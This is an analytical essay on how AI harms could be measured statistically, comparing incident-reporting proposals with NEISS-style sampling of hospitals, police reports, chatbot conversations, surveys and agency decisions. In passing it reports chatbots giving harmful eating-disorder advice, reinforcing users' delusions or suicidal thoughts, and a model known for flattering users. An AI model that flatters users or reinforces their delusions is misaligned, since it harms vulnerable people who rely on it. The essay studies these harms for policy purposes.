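To allow for error, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They drew random values within those ranges many times. In 59 percent of the draws, exposure rose and the rate of harm fell. In 10 percent both rose, and in 32 percent the changes were too small to classify. The two factors are rough judgments, so these percentages are weaker evidence than a NEISS confidence interval.

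A count of incidents also gives the same weight to one person's death and a company's estimate about its whole user base. The 12 matching AIID entries for 2025 include six individual cases, three safety tests and three broader stories, one of them about OpenAI's statement on users with suicidal thoughts. The language model estimated that the entries described between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all from two of the broader stories.

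The researchers declined to give a trend for some harms, such as cyberattacks and deepfake scams, which they could not classify because attackers do not announce their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. They recommend surveys and data from AI companies for harms that are very common or too private for anyone to report. This is close to the reasoning behind NEISS, although they take epidemiology in general as their model.

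### Who proposes what

A "NEISS for AI" would be one response to these problems, but five of the main policy papers on AI incidents do not propose it. They recommend systems that rely on reports from companies, professionals or the public, and they take their examples from other industries.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) suggests a national system through which outsiders could complain about algorithms, so that regulators know which ones to audit. Its examples include the Food and Drug Administration's reports on drug side effects, confidential reports on aviation safety, a federal database of software vulnerabilities, and complaints about banks and lenders. The CPSC appears only in an appendix, as an example of product testing by outsiders, for the rule that accredited laboratories must test toys for children aged 12 or under. The paper does not mention injury statistics.

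Two papers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology discuss the design of reports in more detail. One of them, *AI Incident Collection* by Frase and Dixon, draws on banking. American banks must file a standard form for every transaction over $10,000, and criminals learned to stay below the limit. Banks now also file reports, which include free text, on anything they find suspicious. These reports are harder to analyze than the standard forms but much better at exposing new kinds of crime.

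In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) draw on incident reporting in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity. They propose that companies be legally required to report certain incidents, and that other organizations and the public be able to report voluntarily. They also propose an independent board to investigate the worst cases, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for plane crashes.

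Their main evidence against relying on voluntary reporting comes from New York hospitals. A mandatory state system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a voluntary national system received 176 reports from the state over a similar period. The two systems used different definitions, so mandatory reporting does not explain the whole gap. Still, the more than sixtyfold difference shows how much a count can depend on reporting rules.

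In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues at Stanford University propose AI incident reporting modeled on the systems for drugs, vaccines, transport and cybersecurity. They would start with a narrow legal duty to report the most severe events and accept voluntary reports of the rest. Agencies that already collect reports in their fields would also collect the AI cases. The researchers acknowledge that reports convey little about the size of a risk unless someone also knows how often people use the AI models. NEISS-style statistics would help to fill this gap, though the paper's main text does not mention NEISS.

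*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares nine industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and its main text mentions neither NEISS nor the CPSC. It describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System as the gold standard for voluntary reporting. NASA runs the system but does not regulate airlines, so pilots and other staff can report mistakes with less fear of punishment. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

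However, Wei and Heim doubt that it would transfer to AI. When American railroads got a similar system, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. AI harms are also spread over many sectors instead of one.

ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) calls for a voluntary national hub for reports of AI failures and misuse. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) also wants Congress to set up a reporting system. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends better monitoring of AI after release and cites reporting systems for aviation, vehicle defects, vaccines and cyberattacks.

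*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) uses NEISS to test AI systems rather than to measure harm. The researchers had a language model turn the records of 338,265 injuries from 2023 into imagined situations, told by the injured person or someone nearby. They used these to test whether AI systems that might control robots recognize everyday dangers. They treated NEISS as a large collection of ways people get hurt and did not need its national estimates.

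None of these authors, therefore, proposed measuring AI harm with a probability sample. Several describe the problem such a sample would address, but their solution is more and better reports.

### What reports can find that a sample may miss

That preference is reasonable because a single report can reveal a harm that nobody had thought to look for. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association took down its chatbot, Tessa, after reports that it was giving advice that could harm people with eating disorders. The problem was clear without a national estimate. A sample of a few dozen institutions could easily have missed it, and staff who code records from a fixed list would have had no category for it.

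Reports also provide more information about causes. A clinician may note that a patient had been talking to a chatbot, but is unlikely to record the conversation or the model version. An investigator who starts from a report can ask for both, much as the CPSC's investigators do when a product fails.

Incident reports also have the advantage of including near misses. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1 percent caused major harm. Staff can learn from all of these incidents, but an event that hurts no one rarely brings anybody to an emergency department.

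Reports can even give a rough idea of where risk is high. Raji and colleagues cite research in which complaints about nursing homes predicted later inspection results. But they also warn that some people complain less than others. Residents of low-income and minority neighborhoods, for instance, are less likely to call a city hotline about bad streets. A city that sent repair crews where most complaints came from would neglect those neighborhoods, and an AI regulator could make the same mistake.

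### Why new reporting laws will not produce a rate

Governments have begun to require some reports of AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues describe two such requirements in the EU's AI Act. Companies that provide or use "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI for hiring and law enforcement, must report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report them to the EU's AI Office. The reports lead to individual investigations, but the law does not require anyone to combine or publish them, and its definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms.

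California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act are narrower. They apply to a handful of companies that develop the most advanced models, and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. New York's duties begin in 2027. California also has a hotline for the public. Mengesha and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that no other jurisdiction had AI-specific reporting duties, but Wei and Heim also list China and South Korea.

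Reports made under these requirements will not show how often AI harms people in a given country. A chatbot that gives one person dangerous advice would fall far below the thresholds in California and New York. In the EU, the number of reports will depend on which incidents companies notice and how they interpret the definition. Even a complete set of incident reports would lack the total number of conversations or decisions, which is needed to calculate a rate.

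California's older rules for testing self-driving cars avoid both problems. They require companies to report every collision, however minor, and every mile driven autonomously, so anyone can calculate the number of collisions per mile. The state can enforce this because a small number of companies run identifiable fleets under its permits.

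## Which AI harms could be sampled, and where

Most AI harms involve products that millions of people use without the permits and mileage reports that California requires for test cars, so an agency that wanted a national figure would have to take a sample. The argument for copying NEISS has four premises:

1. Harmed people come to a known set of collection points.
2. The records made there show whether AI was involved.
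3. Someone can write a case definition that stays stable and that different coders apply in the same way.
4. The sample catches enough cases for a usable estimate.

A wrist broken on a trampoline meets all four. The table applies them to five AI harms.

| Harm | What fails at emergency departments | Better collection point | Its main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car crash | Record of AI involvement, number of cases | Police crash reports, plus mandatory company reports | Police never hear about many minor crashes |
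| Self-harm after chatbot use | Record of AI involvement, case definition | Emergency departments with an added question, or samples of conversations | Patients may not disclose use; companies control the conversations |
| Voice-clone fraud | Victims have no reason to come | Fraud complaints or population surveys | Many victims don't complain; respondents misjudge whether a voice was cloned |
| Wrongful automated denial of benefits | Victims have no reason to come | The benefit agency's own decisions | The agency's file may be wrong or incomplete |
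| Rare catastrophe | Number of cases | None; investigate each event | Does not apply |

### Self-driving cars and police reports

People hurt in a crash go to emergency departments, but a clinician treating a broken rib has little reason to record whether software was steering. A police officer at the scene is more likely to find out. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) already takes a probability sample of police reports through its Crash Report Sampling System (CRSS).

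NHTSA's *Crash Report Sampling System Analytical User's Manual, 2016-2024* (2026) describes three stages of selection. NHTSA grouped 3,117 counties into 707 areas and sampled them, giving areas with more traffic and crashes a higher chance of selection. It then samples police jurisdictions within each chosen area, and crash reports within each chosen jurisdiction. A report's basic weight is one divided by the product of the three chances of selection. If an area had a chance of 1 in 10, a jurisdiction 1 in 4 and a report 1 in 3, the report would stand for 120 crashes. The actual average for 2024 is similar, since NHTSA coded 51,658 reports out of more than 6 million.

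Participation is much higher than in NEISS. In 2024, 60 of the 61 selected areas and 276 of the 295 selected police jurisdictions cooperated. Collectors also sort the reports before sampling them, so they can take more of the kinds that matter most. Crashes that kill or injure a pedestrian make up 2.3 percent of all crashes but 9 percent of the target sample.

CRSS has separate fields for whether a vehicle had an automation system, the highest level it had, and the highest level engaged at the time of the crash, but an officer has to get that information from the driver or the car. Even the alcohol field, which covers something police routinely look for, was marked unknown or not reported in 39.1 percent of crashes in 2024.

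People use driver assistance in ordinary cars all over the country, so CRSS is a reasonable place to sample its harms. A full count works better for driverless taxis, because they operate in a limited number of cities and an estimate would depend heavily on which of those cities are among the 60 areas. NHTSA requires named companies to report a crash that causes certain damage or injury if an automated driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) objects that this includes crashes in which a person was driving at the moment of impact. IIHS asked NHTSA to record the exact level of automation in use immediately before impact and to grade injuries on the scale that police use.

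The second request matters for comparing software with human drivers. About half of all crashes are never reported to the police, and most of those cause only minor damage, according to *Crash Report Sampling System (CRSS)*, a page from the federal Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion. If a company reports every scraped bumper and human drivers don't, its cars will look more dangerous than they are. A fair comparison would apply the same severity threshold to both.

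### Chatbot use in medical records

Serious self-harm often brings people to an emergency department, so the first premise largely holds, except for people who die before arriving. The second premise is much weaker. Two groups of researchers have searched medical records to see how often clinicians mention chatbots.

Aarhus University's *New research* reports on the records of nearly 54,000 patients who had contact with psychiatric services in central Denmark between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers searched 10.7 million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two assessors read these notes independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. They judged that chatbot use may have harmed 38 patients, including 11 who had delusions and six who had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves. Another 32 had used chatbots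 in ways that seemed constructive, for example to understand their symptoms or for company.

The 126 patients are 0.23 percent of the total. Most chatbot use probably went unrecorded because nobody systematically asked about it. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25 to 50 percent of respondents used such chatbots for their mental health, although some covered only existing chatbot users. If even a tenth of the Danish patients had used a chatbot, the notes mentioned it for about one user in 43.

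Unrecorded use makes any total too low and distorts the trend. Mentions rose over the study period, and Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, thinks greater awareness among staff explains part of the rise. Scaling the records up with hospital weights would not help, because the weights correct for hospitals outside the sample, not for use that nobody asked about.

The other search covered Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee from December 2022 to April 2026. In *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, three raters read the notes of 73 patients with psychosis whose records mentioned AI. They rated 28 as cases of "AI psychosis", a media label for psychosis linked to chatbot use, and 17 as having had neutral interactions with AI. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no documented conversations with it. A keyword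 count would therefore have included as many of these patients as rated cases of AI psychosis.

Of the 28 patients with "AI psychosis", 17 were in their first psychotic episode, a higher share than in the other groups. This could be because people in the early phases are more vulnerable, or because clinicians take a fuller history when someone first becomes psychotic. Most of these cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users, in May 2024. But more than half of the study period also came after that date, and chatbot use was growing.

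### A mention is not a cause

The Aarhus researchers stressed that their study does not document a direct causal relationship. Nobody knows how the 38 patients would have fared without a chatbot. The OECD's news-based monitor nevertheless logged the study as an incident in which chatbot use had "directly led to" worsening mental health and even suicides. The entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), carries a notice that the monitor's text does not represent the OECD's official views.

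*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* points out that unrecognized symptoms may also drive someone to use a chatbot heavily, which then makes the symptoms worse. In the case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians regarded the chatbot as one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause.

The NEISS rule of counting any product associated with an injury works for stairs, because a person who falls down them was on them at the time, but it works less well for chatbots. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, 19.2 percent of respondents aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice at some point. Even if chatbots had no effect on anyone, about a fifth of young people who came to hospital after harming themselves would have asked a chatbot for such advice, and probably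 more, because people in distress have more reason to ask.

A case definition therefore has to specify what the chatbot did. *What to make of AI psychosis* (Harvard Gazette, 2026) describes a typology of four roles that AI can play in a delusion: catalyst, amplifier, co-author and object. The Vanderbilt raters used this typology and most often chose "amplifier". A definition could exclude patients for whom AI was only the object, such as someone who believes that an AI is spying on them but has never used one.

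Coders may still disagree about the AI's role in an injury. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, had two people independently classify AI incidents involving children, and measured their agreement on 150 of the 1,331 incidents. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for how the AI had failed. Both are below the 0.80 that researchers conventionally require for firm conclusions. Hospitals already diagnose the injury, so a medical surveillance system would need to classify only the AI's part in it. That resembles classifying how the AI failed, on which the coders agreed less.

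The same researchers describe a case in Almendralejo, Spain, where students used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates. Questions about a patient's own AI use would miss this harm, because the girls in the images had never used the app.

### Random samples of conversations

AI companies have a more direct record of what a chatbot did. A random sample of conversations could show how often the chatbot encouraged self-harm, and the company would also know the total number of conversations, which measures exposure. These measurements would replace the assumptions behind the chatbot self-harm estimate.

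Harmful conversations are rare, so reviewers would need to oversample the suspicious ones, as NHTSA does with pedestrian crashes. Suppose a company has 100 million conversations and software flags 200,000 of them. Reviewers read 2,000 flagged conversations, each with a weight of 100, and 2,000 of the others, each with a weight of 49,900. If 500 of the flagged conversations are harmful, they represent 50,000 harmful conversations. A single harmful conversation among the others would add 49,900 and almost double the estimate. The estimate's precision therefore depends on how well the software finds harmful conversations.

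AI companies already collect some relevant data. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's Clio system, which groups batches of conversations by topic and uses the company's Claude model to label the groups. OpenAI has said that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of a possible mental health emergency such as psychosis or mania (Health Tech World, *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms*, 2025). With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people, but the figure counts everyone who may be in crisis, whether or not the chatbot harmed them.

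The main bias is that each company decides what to look for and what to publish. McBain and colleagues, whose August 2026 study of public chatbot conversations was summarized by Epocrates, call for standardized reporting so that outsiders can compare products. An independent body could draw the sample itself, but it would still miss models that people run on their own computers.

Single conversations are also the wrong unit for some harms. Clinicians describe users who drift toward delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, as *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* explains. Each message may look harmless on its own. Reviewers would have to sample users and read all of each user's conversations over several weeks, which is far more intrusive. The conversations also wouldn't show what happened to the user afterwards. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco are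 analyzing chat logs alongside clinical data to look for early signs of a crisis (MDLinx, *AI-induced psychosis*), but this requires access to both sets of records.

### Fraud complaints and surveys

Someone who sends money to a criminal imitating a grandchild's voice may tell a bank, the police, the FBI or nobody. Complaints to the FBI, the obvious source, count only victims who come forward, and a victim may never learn that the voice was synthetic. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) notes that statistics on "business email compromise", in which criminals impersonate an executive or supplier, include some voice-clone fraud. A rise in complaints labeled as AI fraud could therefore reflect better labeling rather than more fraud.

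Sampling through banks would be closer to the NEISS model. An agency could draw a random sample of banks, then of their fraud claims, and interview the victims. Each claim would have a known chance of selection, but the sample would leave out people who never file one. The interviews would also rarely establish whether the caller's voice was cloned, because few people record their phone calls.

A population survey reaches victims who told no one, but it needs many respondents and is sensitive to mistaken answers. If one adult in 1,000 loses money to voice cloning in a year, a survey of 20,000 adults would find about 20 real victims. If 1 percent of the others wrongly believed that a scammer had cloned a voice, they would add about 200 false reports. A survey could give a good estimate of how many people lost money to phone scams, but a poor one of how many of those scams used AI.

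### Automated denials

When software wrongly refuses someone a benefit, that person has no injury to show a doctor. Some people will appeal, but those who do are likely to have more time, more help or a better understanding of the rules. Dai and colleagues propose collecting reports from the people affected. In their hypothetical example, an activist organization gathers complaints from a bank's loan applicants and finds that financially healthy Black applicants are refused more often. This could uncover discrimination but would not show how many refusals were wrong.

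The agency's own decisions are a much better collection point. The agency has a complete list of the people it turned down and knows which decisions it automated. Suppose it automatically denies a million claims in a year, and independent reviewers re-examine a random 1,000. If they find that 80 of those denials were wrong, the estimate is 80,000 wrongful denials, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 63,000 to 97,000. Reviewing a similar sample of decisions by human staff would show whether the software makes more mistakes than the staff do.

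All four premises hold reasonably well here, with one reservation about the case definition. "Wrongful" is a legal judgment, and reviewers who see only the agency's file may repeat its errors, such as another person's income listed as the claimant's, so they would need to contact some claimants. A public agency could order such a review of itself, but private lenders and insurers would probably open their files only if the law required it.

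### Why rare harms slip through

A perfect record and a clear definition don't help if the sample contains no cases. If each of the 4,723 emergency departments on the CPSC's list had the same chance of being among the 100 selected, one sampled case would represent about 47 nationwide. A harm that caused 50 visits a year would then appear in the sample about once a year on average (50/47.23 ≈ 1.06).

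When events are rare and independent, the number in a sample roughly follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of finding none is e to the power of minus the expected number:

e^−1.06 ≈ 0.35.

In about a third of years, the system would find no cases. In another year it might find two cases and estimate 94 visits, although the true number had not changed. The table shows how the estimates become more precise for more common harms. The last column is the lowest possible coefficient of variation (CV), which is 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of sampled cases.

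| Visits nationwide per year | Expected sampled cases | Chance of finding none | Lowest possible CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.06 | 35% | 0.97 |
| 200 | 4.2 | 1.4% | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 21 | Almost zero | 0.22 |
| 5,000 | 106 | Almost zero | 0.10 |

A harm with 1,000 visits would pass two of the CPSC's tests for a stable estimate but fail the third, which requires an estimate of at least 1,200.

These figures assume equal weights, full participation, cases spread evenly across hospitals, and coders who recognize every case. With only 70 hospitals taking part, the chance of finding no case of the rarest harm would rise to 48 percent. But large hospitals have lower weights and treat more patients, so the average case represents closer to 30 visits, as it does for trampoline injuries, which would lower the chance to 19 percent. Unrecorded AI use makes a bigger difference than participation or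 weights. If clinicians noted AI involvement in one case out of five, a harm would need to cause about 6,000 visits a year for the estimate to reach 1,200.

The calculation gives absurd results for a catastrophe that happens only once. If the victims went to a hospital outside the sample, the estimate would be zero catastrophes, and if they went to one inside it, the estimate would be 47. People would already know about the event, and they would want to learn how it happened, whether other systems have the same fault and how to prevent a second one, which only an investigation can show.

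NHTSA does not rely on sampling for its most serious cases either. It keeps a separate count of fatal crashes. The sampling system that preceded CRSS gave significantly lower estimates of fatal crashes than this count, according to ODPHP, and NHTSA now adjusts the CRSS weights to match the count. It also runs Special Crash Investigations alongside the sample, according to its *Crash Report Sampling System (CRSS) Motor Vehicle Crash Data Collection* (2023).

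### A possible pilot

Self-harm after chatbot use is the best candidate for a test in emergency departments, because these patients already come in and the main obstacle is that nobody asks them about chatbots. An agency could draw 20 hospitals at random from those in NEISS. Staff would ask every patient aged 12 or over who came in with self-harm, suicidal thoughts or psychosis: "In the past week, did you talk with an AI chatbot about how you were feeling or about hurting yourself?" If the patient said yes, staff would ask which chatbot and how often.

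Clinicians have begun to write such questions. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* covers use, reasons for use, attachment, reality and risk, and effect on functioning. *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort* (Lindo, 2026) reports on 28 patients in Nigeria whose clinicians added AI questions to their interviews. Twelve named an AI-related source of stress, and three said that a distressing exchange with a chatbot had worsened their suicidal thoughts. This suggests that patients will talk about chatbots when asked, but the group is too small to give a rate, and the paper's account of how 38 patients became 28 is inconsistent.

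The written definition could have three levels:

- *Use:* the patient talked with a chatbot about their distress in the week before the visit.
- *Relevant content:* the patient or a relative says that the chatbot encouraged the act, supplied a method or reinforced a delusion.
- *Confirmed content:* an interviewer has seen the conversation.

Publishing all three separately would keep readers from mistaking a mention for a claim about cause. Staff should also ask the same question of patients of similar age with unrelated injuries, such as sprained ankles. If both groups used chatbots equally often, use alone would explain little. A difference would still not prove that chatbots caused the harm, since distressed people may seek them out. The hospitals could also ask the question only in randomly chosen weeks and keep ordinary notes in the others. Comparing the two sets of records would show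 how much chatbot use normally goes unrecorded.

Follow-up interviews would supply details that a busy nurse cannot collect, including the AI conversation itself if the patient agrees to share it. They should start in the hospital where possible, because later contact would probably miss most patients. If 10,000 patients in the main group answered the question and 5 percent said yes, contacting those 500 later would produce only 45 to 110 interviews at the completion rates that the CPSC achieved for scooters and bicycles.

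A separate survey would measure exposure, and the youth survey is a useful model. It used a nationally representative panel run by the research organization RAND, and 1,009 of the 1,727 young people invited completed it (AJMC, 2026). But a survey for the pilot would have to cover all ages and ask about use in the past week, because the number of people who have ever used a chatbot cannot serve as the denominator for visits in a given year. People who decline the survey may also use chatbots more or less than those who answer.

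Asking the question would take little staff time, about 330 hours for 10,000 patients and 10,000 others at one minute each. Interviews, training and the survey would cost more. Once the CPSC moves to electronic transfer, hospitals would also need a field for the answer, or software would have to search for it in free text.

Patients may not answer honestly if they worry about privacy. In the youth survey, 63.3 percent of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told no one about it. A teenager may refuse to answer if a parent is in the room, and the chatbot conversation may contain far more than the hospital needs. Hospitals should therefore remove names before sending answers to the agency, and interviewers should ask for consent before they see any conversation. The dispute over NEISS-R suggests that hospitals would resist broader data collection.

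The CPSC may not have the legal authority to run the pilot, because its remit is consumer products and it is unclear whether a chatbot counts as one. NEISS also no longer covers most deliberate self-harm by anyone over 12, now that the CDC's All Injury Program has stopped. A health agency would probably have to sponsor the pilot and pay for the wider case definition. NHTSA set a precedent for sharing the hospitals when it obtained its figures on vehicle-related injuries outside crashes from a special study in the All Injury Program. The sponsor would also need federal clearance to collect the data. When NHTSA (2022) sought clearance for a revised CRSS with added special studies, it had to justify the studies and declare 7,000 more hours of work a year.
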